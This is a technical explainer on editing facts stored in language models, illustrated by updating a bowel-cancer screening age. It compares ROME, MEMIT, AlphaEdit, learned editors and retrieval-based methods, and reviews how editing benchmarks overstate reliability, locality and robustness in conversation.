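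This subject-relation-object format has no slot for conditions or dates. A condition such as "adults at average risk" has to go into the subject or be left out. The same applies to the organization that gives the advice, because an editor can't store two different objects for the same subject and relation.

Ordinary training on a sentence with the new figure could also change the answer, but it does nothing to protect the model's other knowledge. Editing methods differ mainly in how they try to protect that knowledge.

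### A layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model combines attention, which carries information between positions in the text, with a feed-forward part, which works on one position at a time. The feed-forward part consists mainly of two matrices. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that point, then, leaving out some details,

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, h), \qquad m = W k$$

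where $\sigma$ is a simple function such as setting negative numbers to zero. The model adds the result $m$ to the token's representation and passes it on.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposes viewing this as a memory. Each number in $k$ measures how strongly the input matches some pattern, and each column of $W$ is what the layer adds when that pattern is present. A layer typically has about four times as many of these patterns as the token's representation has numbers (*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025).

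The editing methods below use a slightly different version, in which the whole list $k$ is one key and the whole output $m$ is one value. A single matrix $W$ then holds many key-value pairs, as long as multiplying it by each key gives roughly the right value. In the clinic's model, one key would stand for "bowel-cancer screening", and its value would include the starting age of 50.

### Causal tracing

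Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the parts of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, that matter most when it recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and software records its internal state at every token and layer.
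2. In the corrupted run, software adds random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes much less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but software puts back the clean state at one token and one layer. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that state carried information about the fact.

The effect of a state is the probability of the right answer in the third run minus its probability in the second. Across 1,000 facts that the model could complete correctly, noise lowered the average probability from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one state helped most at two positions. One was the end of the prompt, as expected, because the answer comes next. The other was the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state in the middle layers recovered 8.7 percentage points. The model processes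 text from left to right, so this is the first position at which it has processed the whole name.

The effect at that token seemed to come mostly from the feed-forward layers. Restoring the output of ten neighboring feed-forward layers there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. In another test, the researchers restored a clean state but held the feed-forward outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher ones still worked. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

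The pattern doesn't hold for every name. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric", "Electric" hardly mattered.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit should work best there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They edited each fact at nine layers with ROME, which Meng and colleagues built on their tracing results, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect at the same layer.

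The tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result for the individual fact raised this to 94.8%.

These figures slightly overstate the case. ROME's success score averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and the 94.7% probably reflects little more than the last layer being a bad choice. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

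A model may build up information over many layers, so a strong enough change in one layer could override what the others contribute. For example, an edit in layer 6 could change a fact stored in layers 16 to 20.

Hase and colleagues still accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME's edits do work better on average. Meng and colleagues had also found that, averaged over many facts, edits in the middle layers generalize best. The middle layers can therefore be a good default even if tracing a particular fact adds nothing. Hase and colleagues used short English prompts and two models that are small by current standards, so larger models might behave differently. For the clinic, it makes more sense to try an edit at several layers and test the results than to trace the screening age first.

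### ROME's update

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes one feed-forward matrix $W$ in one layer. It first needs a key for the subject and a value that expresses the new fact.

To get the key $k_*$, software runs the model on short random texts that end in "bowel-cancer screening" and averages the keys at the last token. To get the value $v_*$, it searches for a list of numbers $z$ that would produce the right answer if the layer output it at that token:

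$$v_* = \arg\min_z\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o^* \mid x_j + p) \;+\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big)$$

Here $x_j$ is one of the random texts, $p$ is a prompt such as "Bowel-cancer screening starts at age", and $o^*$ is "45". $P_z$ and $P$ are the model's probabilities with and without $z$ inserted. The first term falls as "45" becomes more likely. The second penalises changes in the model's predictions for the prompt $p'$, "Bowel-cancer screening is a", so that the model still treats screening as a medical test after the edit. No weights change during this search.

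ROME then writes the pair into the matrix. Let $K$ hold the existing keys, one per column, and $V$ their values. The new matrix $W'$ should match the old pairs as closely as possible and the new pair exactly:

$$\min_{W'} \|W'K - V\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad W'k_* = v_*$$

The derivation assumes that the old matrix was already the best fit to the old pairs. In that case, by the standard condition for least squares,

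$$W K K^\top = V K^\top$$

To include the constraint, add a list of unknown multipliers $\Lambda$, one for each number in $v_*$, and set the derivative with respect to $W'$ to zero:

$$W' K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. Writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ and assuming that it has an inverse, this leaves

$$(W' - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top, \qquad \text{so} \qquad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top$$

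Multiplying by $k_*$ and requiring the result to equal $v_*$ gives $\Lambda$, and so the full update:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the difference between the value the layer should output for the subject and the value it outputs now. $C$ measures how heavily the existing keys use each direction, and multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ turns it away from the most heavily used directions. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited layer outputs exactly $v_*$ for $k_*$.

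Nobody has a list of all the keys stored in a model, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys that they collected by running the model on Wikipedia articles. They didn't need to know its overall scale, because $C^{-1}$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so any constant factor cancels. Some later accounts, including *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026), leave $C$ out. This is equivalent to replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, which removes ROME's protection for existing keys.

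### A worked case

Take a layer with two-number keys and values, where both $W$ and $C$ are the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The subject's key is $k_* = (1, 0)$, and its new value should be $v_* = (0, 1)$. The gap is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1, 1)$ and the denominator is 1, so

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

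| Key | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited subject | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works, and the key at a right angle to the edited one keeps its value. The third key overlaps the edited one, so its value changes by 0.6 times as much. In the clinic's model, that key might belong to "breast-cancer screening", a subject similar to the edited one.

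The matrix $C$ can reduce this damage. Suppose the layer's stored keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each and $(0.6, 0.8)$ a hundred times. Then

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 37 & 48 \\ 48 & 65 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the same edit moves the value of the common key only to about $(0.59, 0.81)$. But the rare key $(0,1)$, which was safe before, now gives about $(0.74, 0.26)$. ROME protects what the model uses often at the expense of what it uses rarely. An uncommon medical fact could easily fall into the second group.

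ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. The researchers did not investigate numerical knowledge, so an edit may only attach the word "45" to the subject. To answer a 47-year-old patient correctly, the model must also infer that 47 is past the starting age.

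### MEMIT: many facts at once

A hospital group might have thousands of facts to update. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to such batches with a method called MEMIT. It puts the new keys in the columns of $K_1$ and the new values in $M_1$, and changes the matrix by

$$\Delta = R K_1^\top \left(C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top\right)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W K_1$$

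$R$ holds the gaps for all the new facts. $C_0$ has the same role as $C$, but its size now matters. It is the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of keys, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, typically 15,000. A larger $\lambda$ gives the old facts more weight.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference is that ROME requires the new fact to fit exactly, while MEMIT only minimizes the error on old and new facts together. In the worked case, with $C_0$ equal to the identity matrix, MEMIT would move the edited key's value only halfway, to $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the overlapping key's value half as far as under ROME, to $(0.3, 1.1)$. In exchange, MEMIT can edit any number of facts with one formula.

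MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J), so that no single matrix has to change much. For each fact, it first finds the state that the last of these layers should produce at the subject's final token. In GPT-J, it then edits the first layer to cover a sixth of the distance to that state, runs the model again to measure the remaining distance, edits the second layer to cover a fifth of that, and so on until the last layer covers the rest. It has to rerun the model each time because changing one layer alters the keys in every later layer.

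On GPT-J, 10,000 edits took 7.4 hours with MEMIT and 12.3 hours with ROME, which had to make them one at a time. Most of MEMIT's work could run in parallel, which should make it much faster.

### AlphaEdit: keeping changes away from stored keys

With MEMIT, every edit costs the old facts something. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, instead confine the change to directions that the stored keys don't use. They collect the keys of 100,000 Wikipedia facts in a matrix $K_0$, compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$, and keep only those with an eigenvalue of zero, as the columns of $\hat{U}$. These are the unused directions. The projection

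$$P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$$

removes every other direction from a change $\Delta$. Since $\Delta P K_0 = 0$,

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0$$

and all the stored keys keep their values, however large the change is. AlphaEdit then looks for the $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2$$

where $V_1$ holds the new values. The first term fits the new facts, the second keeps the change small, and the third protects facts from earlier edits, whose keys are in $K_p$. With $R$ again standing for the gaps, the solution is

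$$\Delta P = R K_1^\top P\,(S P + I)^{-1}, \qquad S = K_1 K_1^\top + K_p K_p^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $S$ combines the keys of the new facts with those of earlier edits. The projection depends only on the stored keys, so software computes it once and reuses it for every later edit.

In the worked case, if $(0,1)$ is the only stored key, the direction $(1,0)$ is free and the edit can go ahead. If $(0.6, 0.8)$ is also stored, the two keys span both dimensions, $P$ becomes zero, and no edit is possible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, but 100,000 keys leave hardly any of them completely unused. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is below 0.01, which makes the guarantee approximate. The guarantee also covers only facts whose keys resemble those in the sample, so it may not cover a rare screening rule.

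Suresh and Hariharan found that the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits. They also point out that the method's code depends on how a particular model arranges its matrices. Phi-3, for example, merges some matrices that earlier models keep separate.

### Editors that learn to edit

Another approach is to train a second network to produce the edits. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) present one called KnowledgeEditor in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*. They tested it on a question-answering model and on a version of BERT that judged claims true or false without looking anything up. The second use would be relevant to the clinic, because its checker would also need an edit if it rejected "Screening starts at 45" due to an outdated figure in its own weights.

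KnowledgeEditor receives the input, the model's current answer and the answer it should give. It also uses the gradient, $\nabla_W \mathcal{L}$, which shows for every weight how a small change would affect the loss on the new answer. For each matrix $W$, it produces the change

$$\Delta W = \sigma(\eta)\left(\hat{\alpha} \odot \nabla_W \mathcal{L} + \hat{\beta}\right)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The editor network computes $\hat{\alpha}$, which strengthens or weakens each part of the gradient, and $\hat{\beta}$, which adds a correction. The number $\sigma(\eta)$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the change goes through.

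De Cao and colleagues train the editor to make the new answer likely for several wordings of the input while keeping the model's probabilities on other inputs within a set margin of their original values. They shrink this margin by a fifth whenever more than 90% of edits succeed. They limit the change in the model's predictions rather than in its weights because a tiny change in weights can alter many answers.

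MEND, the method in *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), makes this practical for larger models. The gradient for a matrix that turns 16,384 numbers into 4,096 has about 67 million entries, far too many to feed through an editor network. But for a single training example, the gradient is the product of two lists, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. Together, the lists contain only 20,480 numbers. MEND's small networks transform these lists and multiply the results to get the edit. ROME's edit is also a product of two lists, but ROME calculates them with a formula, while MEND learns from examples how to choose them.

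A learned editor makes edits quickly but takes hours to days to train. Meng and colleagues report that KnowledgeEditor and MEND take about 0.1 seconds per edit on GPT-2 XL, compared with 2 seconds for ROME. If training took ten hours, the editor would have to make about 19,000 edits to save that much time, so a clinic with one outdated figure to correct has no reason to train one. A new version of the model would probably also need a new editor.

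### Leaving the original weights alone

The remaining methods store the correction outside the original weights and apply it when a relevant question arrives. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides them into those that add new weights and those that keep an external memory of texts, internal states or small models.

SERAC, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps a written list of edits. For each question, a small classifier estimates whether any edit applies. If none does, the original model answers. If one does, a second, smaller model answers using both the question and the edit. For example, if an edit says that bowel screening starts at 45, the smaller model would answer a patient who asks when to start, while the original model would answer a question about parking. Classification is the hardest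 step, because the classifier must detect that "Is 47 too young for a colonoscopy?" falls under the edit and that a question about breast-cancer screening doesn't. The smaller model may also write worse answers than the original. Mitchell and colleagues tested SERAC on up to 75 edits.

GRACE, from Hartvigsen and colleagues, works inside the network at one chosen layer. It stores the layer's input for the edited question as a key $k_i$, along with a replacement output $v_i$ that leads to the new answer and a radius $\varepsilon_i$. When a new input $h$ arrives, GRACE finds the nearest key:

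$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } \|h - k_i\| < \varepsilon_i \\ \text{the layer's usual output} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the key is $(1,0)$ and the radius is 0.5. The input $(0.9, 0.3)$, perhaps a rewording of the same question, is 0.32 away and gets the full replacement. The input $(0.6, 0.8)$ is 0.89 away and is unchanged, whereas ROME disturbed it. But a rewording that falls just outside the radius still gets the old answer. GRACE widens the radius if a later edit nearby has the same answer, and shrinks it if the answers conflict so that the two regions don't overlap.

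WISE (Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a second copy of one feed-forward matrix and trains only the copy on the new facts. To decide which matrix to use, it compares their outputs for the current key:

$$\|(W_{\text{side}} - W)\,k\| > \varepsilon$$

WISE stores edits in a copy of part of one layer and measures how much the copy's output differs from the original's. Training increases this difference for edited facts and reduces it for unrelated text, so a large difference suggests that the question concerns an edited fact. To keep many edits from overwriting each other, WISE trains different batches on different random parts of the copy and then merges the results.

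The simplest method is to put the new fact in the prompt. A standing instruction such as "Bowel-cancer screening now starts at 45 for adults at average risk" takes about 20 tokens. IKE, a 2023 method by Zheng and colleagues, adds worked examples. Some show the model using a new fact to answer questions about it, including rephrased ones, and others show it keeping its old answers to questions about something else. With many edits, software has to search for the relevant ones first, which makes the method a form of RAG that retrieves single facts instead of documents. The prompt can also include the conditions that a triple leaves out.

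### What each method costs

| Method | What it changes or stores | Cost of an edit | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | One matrix | About 2 seconds on GPT-2 XL | None |
| MEMIT | One matrix in each of several layers | 7.4 hours for 10,000 edits on GPT-J | None |
| AlphaEdit | The same matrices as MEMIT | About the same as MEMIT, plus one projection per model | None |
| KnowledgeEditor, MEND | Weights chosen by a trained editor | About 0.1 seconds on GPT-2 XL, after hours to days of training | None |
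| SERAC | A list of edits and two small models | Adding an entry, once the two models are trained | A classifier, and sometimes the second model |
| GRACE | Keys, replacement outputs and radii | A short search for the replacement output | Comparing the input with the stored keys |
| WISE | A second copy of one matrix | Training the copy | Comparing two outputs |
| Prompt | Text | Writing a sentence | A longer prompt, and a search if there are many edits |

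A model whose original weights are edited runs as fast as before and needs no extra software when it answers. Each external method adds some delay and can fail in a new way, because the classifier, the radius or the comparison can be wrong about whether an edit applies. A fact in the prompt always reaches the model, but the model may still answer from its training.

Edits stored outside the model's weights are easier to inspect and undo. If the Task Force changes the starting age again, the clinic can delete one line from SERAC's list or from the prompt. It can reverse a ROME edit if it keeps the two lists of numbers that produced the change and subtracts their product from the weights. But nobody can tell from those numbers which fact they altered, so the clinic would also need a record of what each edit changed.

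The choice may come down to access, since most of these methods need the model's weights or internal states. A clinic that rents its model usually can't access either, but it can put the new fact in the prompt or build something like SERAC around the model. A clinic that runs an open model on its own computers can use any of these methods.

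## Whether an edit holds

Suppose the clinic runs an open model and has edited its weights so that it answers 45 instead of 50. Asking the edited question again is a weak test, because the model can answer it correctly and still get related questions wrong. Researchers therefore use four measures, each the share of test questions that the model passes.

| Measure | What it tests | Question for the clinic's model | Passing answer |
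|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The edited question | "At what age does bowel-cancer screening start?" | 45 |
| Generalization | Other wordings of it | "How old do I have to be for a first bowel test?" | 45 |
| Locality | Unrelated facts | "At what age does breast-cancer screening start?" | Whatever the model answered before |
| Portability | Conclusions that follow from the new fact | "I am 47; am I due?" | Yes, if at average risk |

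Portability matters most to patients, who usually ask about themselves and not about the guideline.

### Which other answers should change

An edit to one fact should change some other answers and leave the rest alone, but a subject-relation-object triple doesn't specify which. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, analyze the problem with formal logic. Let $K$ be the statements that the model treats as true, and $E$ the edit. Someone must first choose the deduction anchor $A$, the part of $K$ that stays true throughout the edit. The editing boundary, $B(A \cup E)$, is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. The edit should then remove the old statements that the boundary contradicts, $D$, and leave the model with $K'$:

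$$D = \{p \in K : \neg p \in B(A \cup E)\}, \qquad K' = B\big((K \setminus D) \cup E\big)$$

For the clinic, $E$ is "Screening starts at 45 for adults at average risk". If the anchor includes "People are due once they reach the starting age", then a 47-year-old at average risk is due, so "47 is too young" belongs in $D$. "Colonoscopies are ten years apart" stays because it conflicts with nothing. "The 2016 statement set the age at 50" also stays because it is still historically true, though a careless edit could easily overwrite it.

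It isn't always obvious which old statements belong in the anchor. Suppose the model also outputs that breast-cancer screening starts at 50 and that the two kinds of screening start at the same age. After the edit, these statements can't both be true, and the edit doesn't determine which one to drop. The edited model might output that breast-cancer screening now starts at 45 too. Liu and colleagues prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable if the anchor includes every old statement that doesn't directly contradict the edit. An empty anchor also fails, because little then follows from the edit except rewordings of it.

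In logic, a contradiction makes every statement provable. Language models don't reason so strictly, and Liu and colleagues expected a contradiction to make them less certain. They told models that one city was near another in a different country, then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain, and the drop seemed larger in models that reason better. Describing an event that would make a new fact true generally made models more certain than stating the bare fact. These tests show that a bare fact is ambiguous, but they provide little evidence about how edited weights behave, because they put the new information in the prompt. Still, the clinic would do well to describe what the Task Force changed in 2021, and for whom, instead of supplying only the number.

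Two benchmarks from 2023 had already shown that edits often fail to spread. RippleEdits, by Cohen and colleagues, tests whether a model also updates related facts. After an edit that says Lionel Messi has joined Inter Miami, for example, the model should also say that he plays in Major League Soccer. According to *Beyond Memorization* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2025), most methods often failed to carry a change beyond the edited triple. MQuAKE, by Zhong and colleagues, uses questions that take several steps to answer. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the typical failure with a model that learns that Rishi Sunak has become Britain's prime minister and can then name the prime minister but not the prime minister's wife.

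### How the tests inflated the scores

Early papers on editing reported reliability above 90%, partly because of a grading method called teacher forcing. Software feeds the model the correct answer one word at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next word. If the correct answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" and the model would have answered "Stanford", it misses the first word. The software then supplies "Massachusetts", and the model easily predicts the other three words, so it scores 75% on a question it would have got wrong.

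Yang and colleagues drew attention to this in *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025). According to Chen and colleagues, Yang's team found that editing methods failed catastrophically on realistic questions. A later test shows how much teacher forcing can inflate scores. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues put 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a common test set, to an unedited Llama 3 8B. On the questions where the model's own answer disagreed with the reference, the model still scored 37.6% with teacher forcing, but 0.0% when every word had to be right.

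This doesn't matter for the answer "45", which is too short for earlier words to reveal later ones. In a longer reply such as "at 45, for adults at average risk", the earlier words would help the model get the later ones right, and the number could be the only part it got wrong.

### From one edit to a thousand

Ren and colleagues avoided the problem by having each model generate its own answer. They used another model, Qwen2.5 72B, to check whether the answer meant the same as the reference, and its verdicts matched people's in 96% of 250 sampled cases. The table shows the reliability of Llama 3.1 8B on ZsRE over successive edits.

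| Edits made | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| 10 | 73% | 74% | 83% |
| 20 | 43% | 73% | 83% |
| 50 | 2% | 75% | 83% |
| 500 | 2% | 71% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The clinic needs only one edit, so the first row is the relevant one. About four in five single edits worked, but generalization was only 48% to 71% for these methods, and portability was 9% to 13%. The edited model would therefore probably answer "45" when asked for the starting age, but would quite likely still tell a 47-year-old to wait.

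The last row is a concern for a hospital group with many corrections. MEMIT seemed fine at 500 edits and was useless at 1,000, so a check after every hundred edits might have given no warning. How the edits are applied also matters, since Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits in a single batch without a collapse.

Ren and colleagues also edited a reasoning model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained to write out its thinking before answering. These are the scores after a sequence of edits:

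| | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.36 | 6.47 |
| ROME | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| GRACE | 38.00 | 3.00 | 15.50 | 4.03 | 15.13 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.00 | 35.00 | 8.00 | 7.62 | 24.16 |
| SCR | 90.00 | 90.00 | 15.50 | 45.26 | 60.19 |

The locality column counts answers that match the test set's reference. The unedited model matched the reference only 15.5% of the time, although by definition it should score 100 on locality because none of its answers have changed. A score of 15.5 therefore means no visible damage, and AlphaEdit's 8 means the model lost about half of the answers it used to get right. A perfect editor would average about 79, not 100.

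### The retrieval baseline

Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR) stores new facts as sentences in a list, without changing the model's weights. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a search program finds the stored sentences closest in meaning to the question, and the model then picks the most relevant one or rejects them all. If it rejects them all, it answers from its weights. If it picks one, according to *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), the model receives the question, the chosen sentence and an instruction on how to use that sentence.

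Three of the five people who ran the comparison, He, Song and Sun, also invented SCR. They chose the prompts and settings for every method, so the exact margin may be unreliable. But that probably doesn't explain a gap of 36 points, and the result is not surprising, because SCR gives the model the new fact when it answers.

Ren and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving edited models SCR's list. After 100 edits to Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit with the list averaged 57.0, compared with 60.4 for the unedited model with the list. Editing the weights therefore slightly lowered the average when the fact was already in the prompt.

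SCR depends on finding the right sentence. With 100 stored facts, its reliability was 80% when the search returned one sentence and 95% when it returned three. SCR also changes unrelated answers more than its 15.5 suggests. In a second locality test, which compared each answer word for word with the unedited model's, SCR scored 47% after sequential edits, against 11% for AlphaEdit, 76% for WISE and 100% for GRACE. Some of the changes must be harmless rewording, but the test doesn't show how many. GRACE scored 100% because it responds to only a narrow range of questions, which is also why it scored 3% on generalization.

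A change in medical guidance usually involves several facts at once, such as a new age, the group it applies to, and the strength of the recommendation. Ren and colleagues tested such cases with ELKEN, a set of invented events. After a sequence of events, Llama 3.1 8B answered 14% of the questions about them correctly with AlphaEdit and 53% with SCR. On unrelated questions, accuracy fell from 57% to 20% with AlphaEdit and to 51% with SCR.

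### Fragile directions

To explain the collapse, Ren and colleagues look at the geometry of a model's internal states. Each layer outputs a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They recorded these points for $n = 100{,}000$ inputs and worked out the directions in which the points spread. The spread is wide in some directions and almost nil in others. If $\sigma_k$ is the singular value that measures the spread in direction $k$, the typical size of the signal there is $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$. An edit that shifts the output by $c_k$ in that direction has the relative size

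$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

In layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about 303 and the smallest is about 0.0000076. A shift of 0.01 is therefore about 1% of the usual signal in the strongest direction but roughly 420,000 times the usual signal in the weakest. Later layers receive the distorted output and may pass the distortion on. If edits all shift the output in the same direction, the distortion grows in proportion to their number.

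The argument assumes that some directions carry very little signal, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay fixed. The researchers' measurements support the first assumption and mostly support the second. The third fails quickly because the weak directions drift as edits accumulate. Ren and colleagues argue that the damage is therefore worse than their formula predicts. They may be right, but the drift also means that the formula stops describing the model at about the point where the collapse begins.

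Their evidence for a link between distortion and damage is correlational. For ROME, larger distortions went with lower reliability (−0.86) and lower locality (−0.91), while AlphaEdit showed no clear relationship. But distortion and damage both increase with the number of edits, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The single-edit figures are harder to reconcile with the theory. One edit with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit pushed $R_k$ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions, in every layer listed from 5 to 30, yet models still work well enough after one edit. In those layers, a single direction out of 4,096 accounts for nearly all of the average distortion. In several of them, its singular value is tens of millions of times smaller than the largest, too small for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to resolve reliably, so that direction may be little more than rounding error.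 Ren and colleagues present the theory as a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, though the collapse would still be real if it did.

### What AlphaEdit preserves

AlphaEdit did much less damage. Ren and colleagues gave the edited reasoning model five sets of mathematics problems, on which the unedited model averaged 53.5%. ROME reduced that average to 50.7% after 10 edits and to zero after 100. With AlphaEdit it barely changed, at 53.9% after 10 edits and 53.1% after 100. AlphaEdit did slightly lower accuracy on a set of hard science questions, from 28.8% to 24.8%.

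AlphaEdit's success depends on the model. On Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, its scores fell to about zero under sequential editing, whichever settings the researchers tried. On Llama 3.1 8B, changing one setting raised its reliability from 37% to 67%. A clinic could not assume that a published result would hold for its own model.

Ren and colleagues also measured how much time weight edits save when the model answers. AlphaEdit took 14 seconds to make an edit, and the edited model then answered in 0.83 seconds. SCR took no measurable time to add a fact but needed 1.67 seconds per answer. The faster answers would make up for the editing time after about 17 answers. This speed is a serious advantage for a service with millions of users, but an extra second matters little to a patient asking about cancer screening.

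### Better tests of locality

Unedited models score low on locality because of a fault in the test, which Liu, Xu and colleagues have examined. When they put the 2,000 ZsRE questions to Llama 3 8B, its answers agreed with the reference on only about 33%. On the other two thirds, the usual test measures whether an edit has preserved knowledge that the model never had. Even when the model knew the answer, it almost never produced the exact wording that the strict version of the test requires.

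They propose leaving the reference answers out and comparing the model with its earlier self. For each unrelated question $q$, software lists the $k$ most likely next words before the edit, $S_k(q, \theta)$, and after it, $S_k(q, \theta^*)$, and measures the overlap:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_k(q, \theta) \cap S_k(q, \theta^*)|}{k}$$

The table compares this measure, with $k = 1$, to teacher forcing after 2,000 edits on ZsRE.

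| | Teacher-forced accuracy | Same most likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% |

AlphaEdit and MEMIT both seem to have improved the model's unrelated knowledge on the older measure, and AlphaEdit scores higher. On the newer measure, AlphaEdit changed the most likely next word for two thirds of unrelated questions and did more damage than MEMIT. The critique weakens the case against editing in one respect, because the published locality scores are poor evidence of harm, but editing looks worse on the better measure.

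The new measure is limited too, because it covers only the first word of the answer, where a change from "At" to "Screening" is harmless. A simpler check would tell the clinic more. It could save the model's answers to a few hundred ordinary patient questions before the edit, ask the same questions afterwards, and have a nurse read the answers whose meaning has changed.

### Edited models in conversation

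The tests so far use isolated questions. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested edited models in conversation. They took 50 false facts that MEMIT had successfully written into Llama 2 7B, such as "The author of *Misery* is Richard Dawkins". GPT-4 played a user who approached each fact through related topics over several turns, without giving away the edited answer, and people read the transcripts.

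In 38% of the conversations, the model gave the new answer and later went back to the old one. In another 22%, it withdrew the new answer without settling on either. Obvious hallucinations appeared in 78%, including the statement that the United Kingdom borders China across the Pacific Ocean. In the *Misery* conversation, when the user asked about Dawkins's profession, the model correctly answered that he is a biologist, but then gave confused answers about who wrote the novel.

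All of these edits were false, so the model's other knowledge kept leading it back to the truth. The clinic's edit is true, but a model trained on older text has learned many things that fit a starting age of 50, such as advice to book a first colonoscopy after a fiftieth birthday. A conversation that touches on any of them could bring the old figure back. Ma and colleagues also found that popular facts are the hardest to edit robustly, and the old screening age is a popular fact.

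They then tested single edits more systematically on a 7-billion-weight Llama model. The figures show how often it gave the new answer.

| How the user asks | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE (fact in the prompt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the words of the edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% |
| In similar words | 74.7% | 78.2% | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| After a related dialogue, with a pronoun for the subject | 27.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% | 89.5% |
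| By doubting the new answer | 16.9% | 24.2% | 9.0% | 1.3% |

The third row describes how patients write. ROME and MEMIT attach the new fact to its subject, but a follow-up such as "And when should I start?" doesn't name the subject. SERAC's classifier apparently doesn't classify such a question as covered by the edit. Query rewriting, which RAG systems use, should help with this.

Putting the fact in the prompt worked best before the user objected and worst afterward. None of the four methods makes a model keep giving the new fact when the user pushes back. The edit probably doesn't explain all of the results in the last row, because Dutta and colleagues showed that unedited models also give in readily when a user insists on a false answer.

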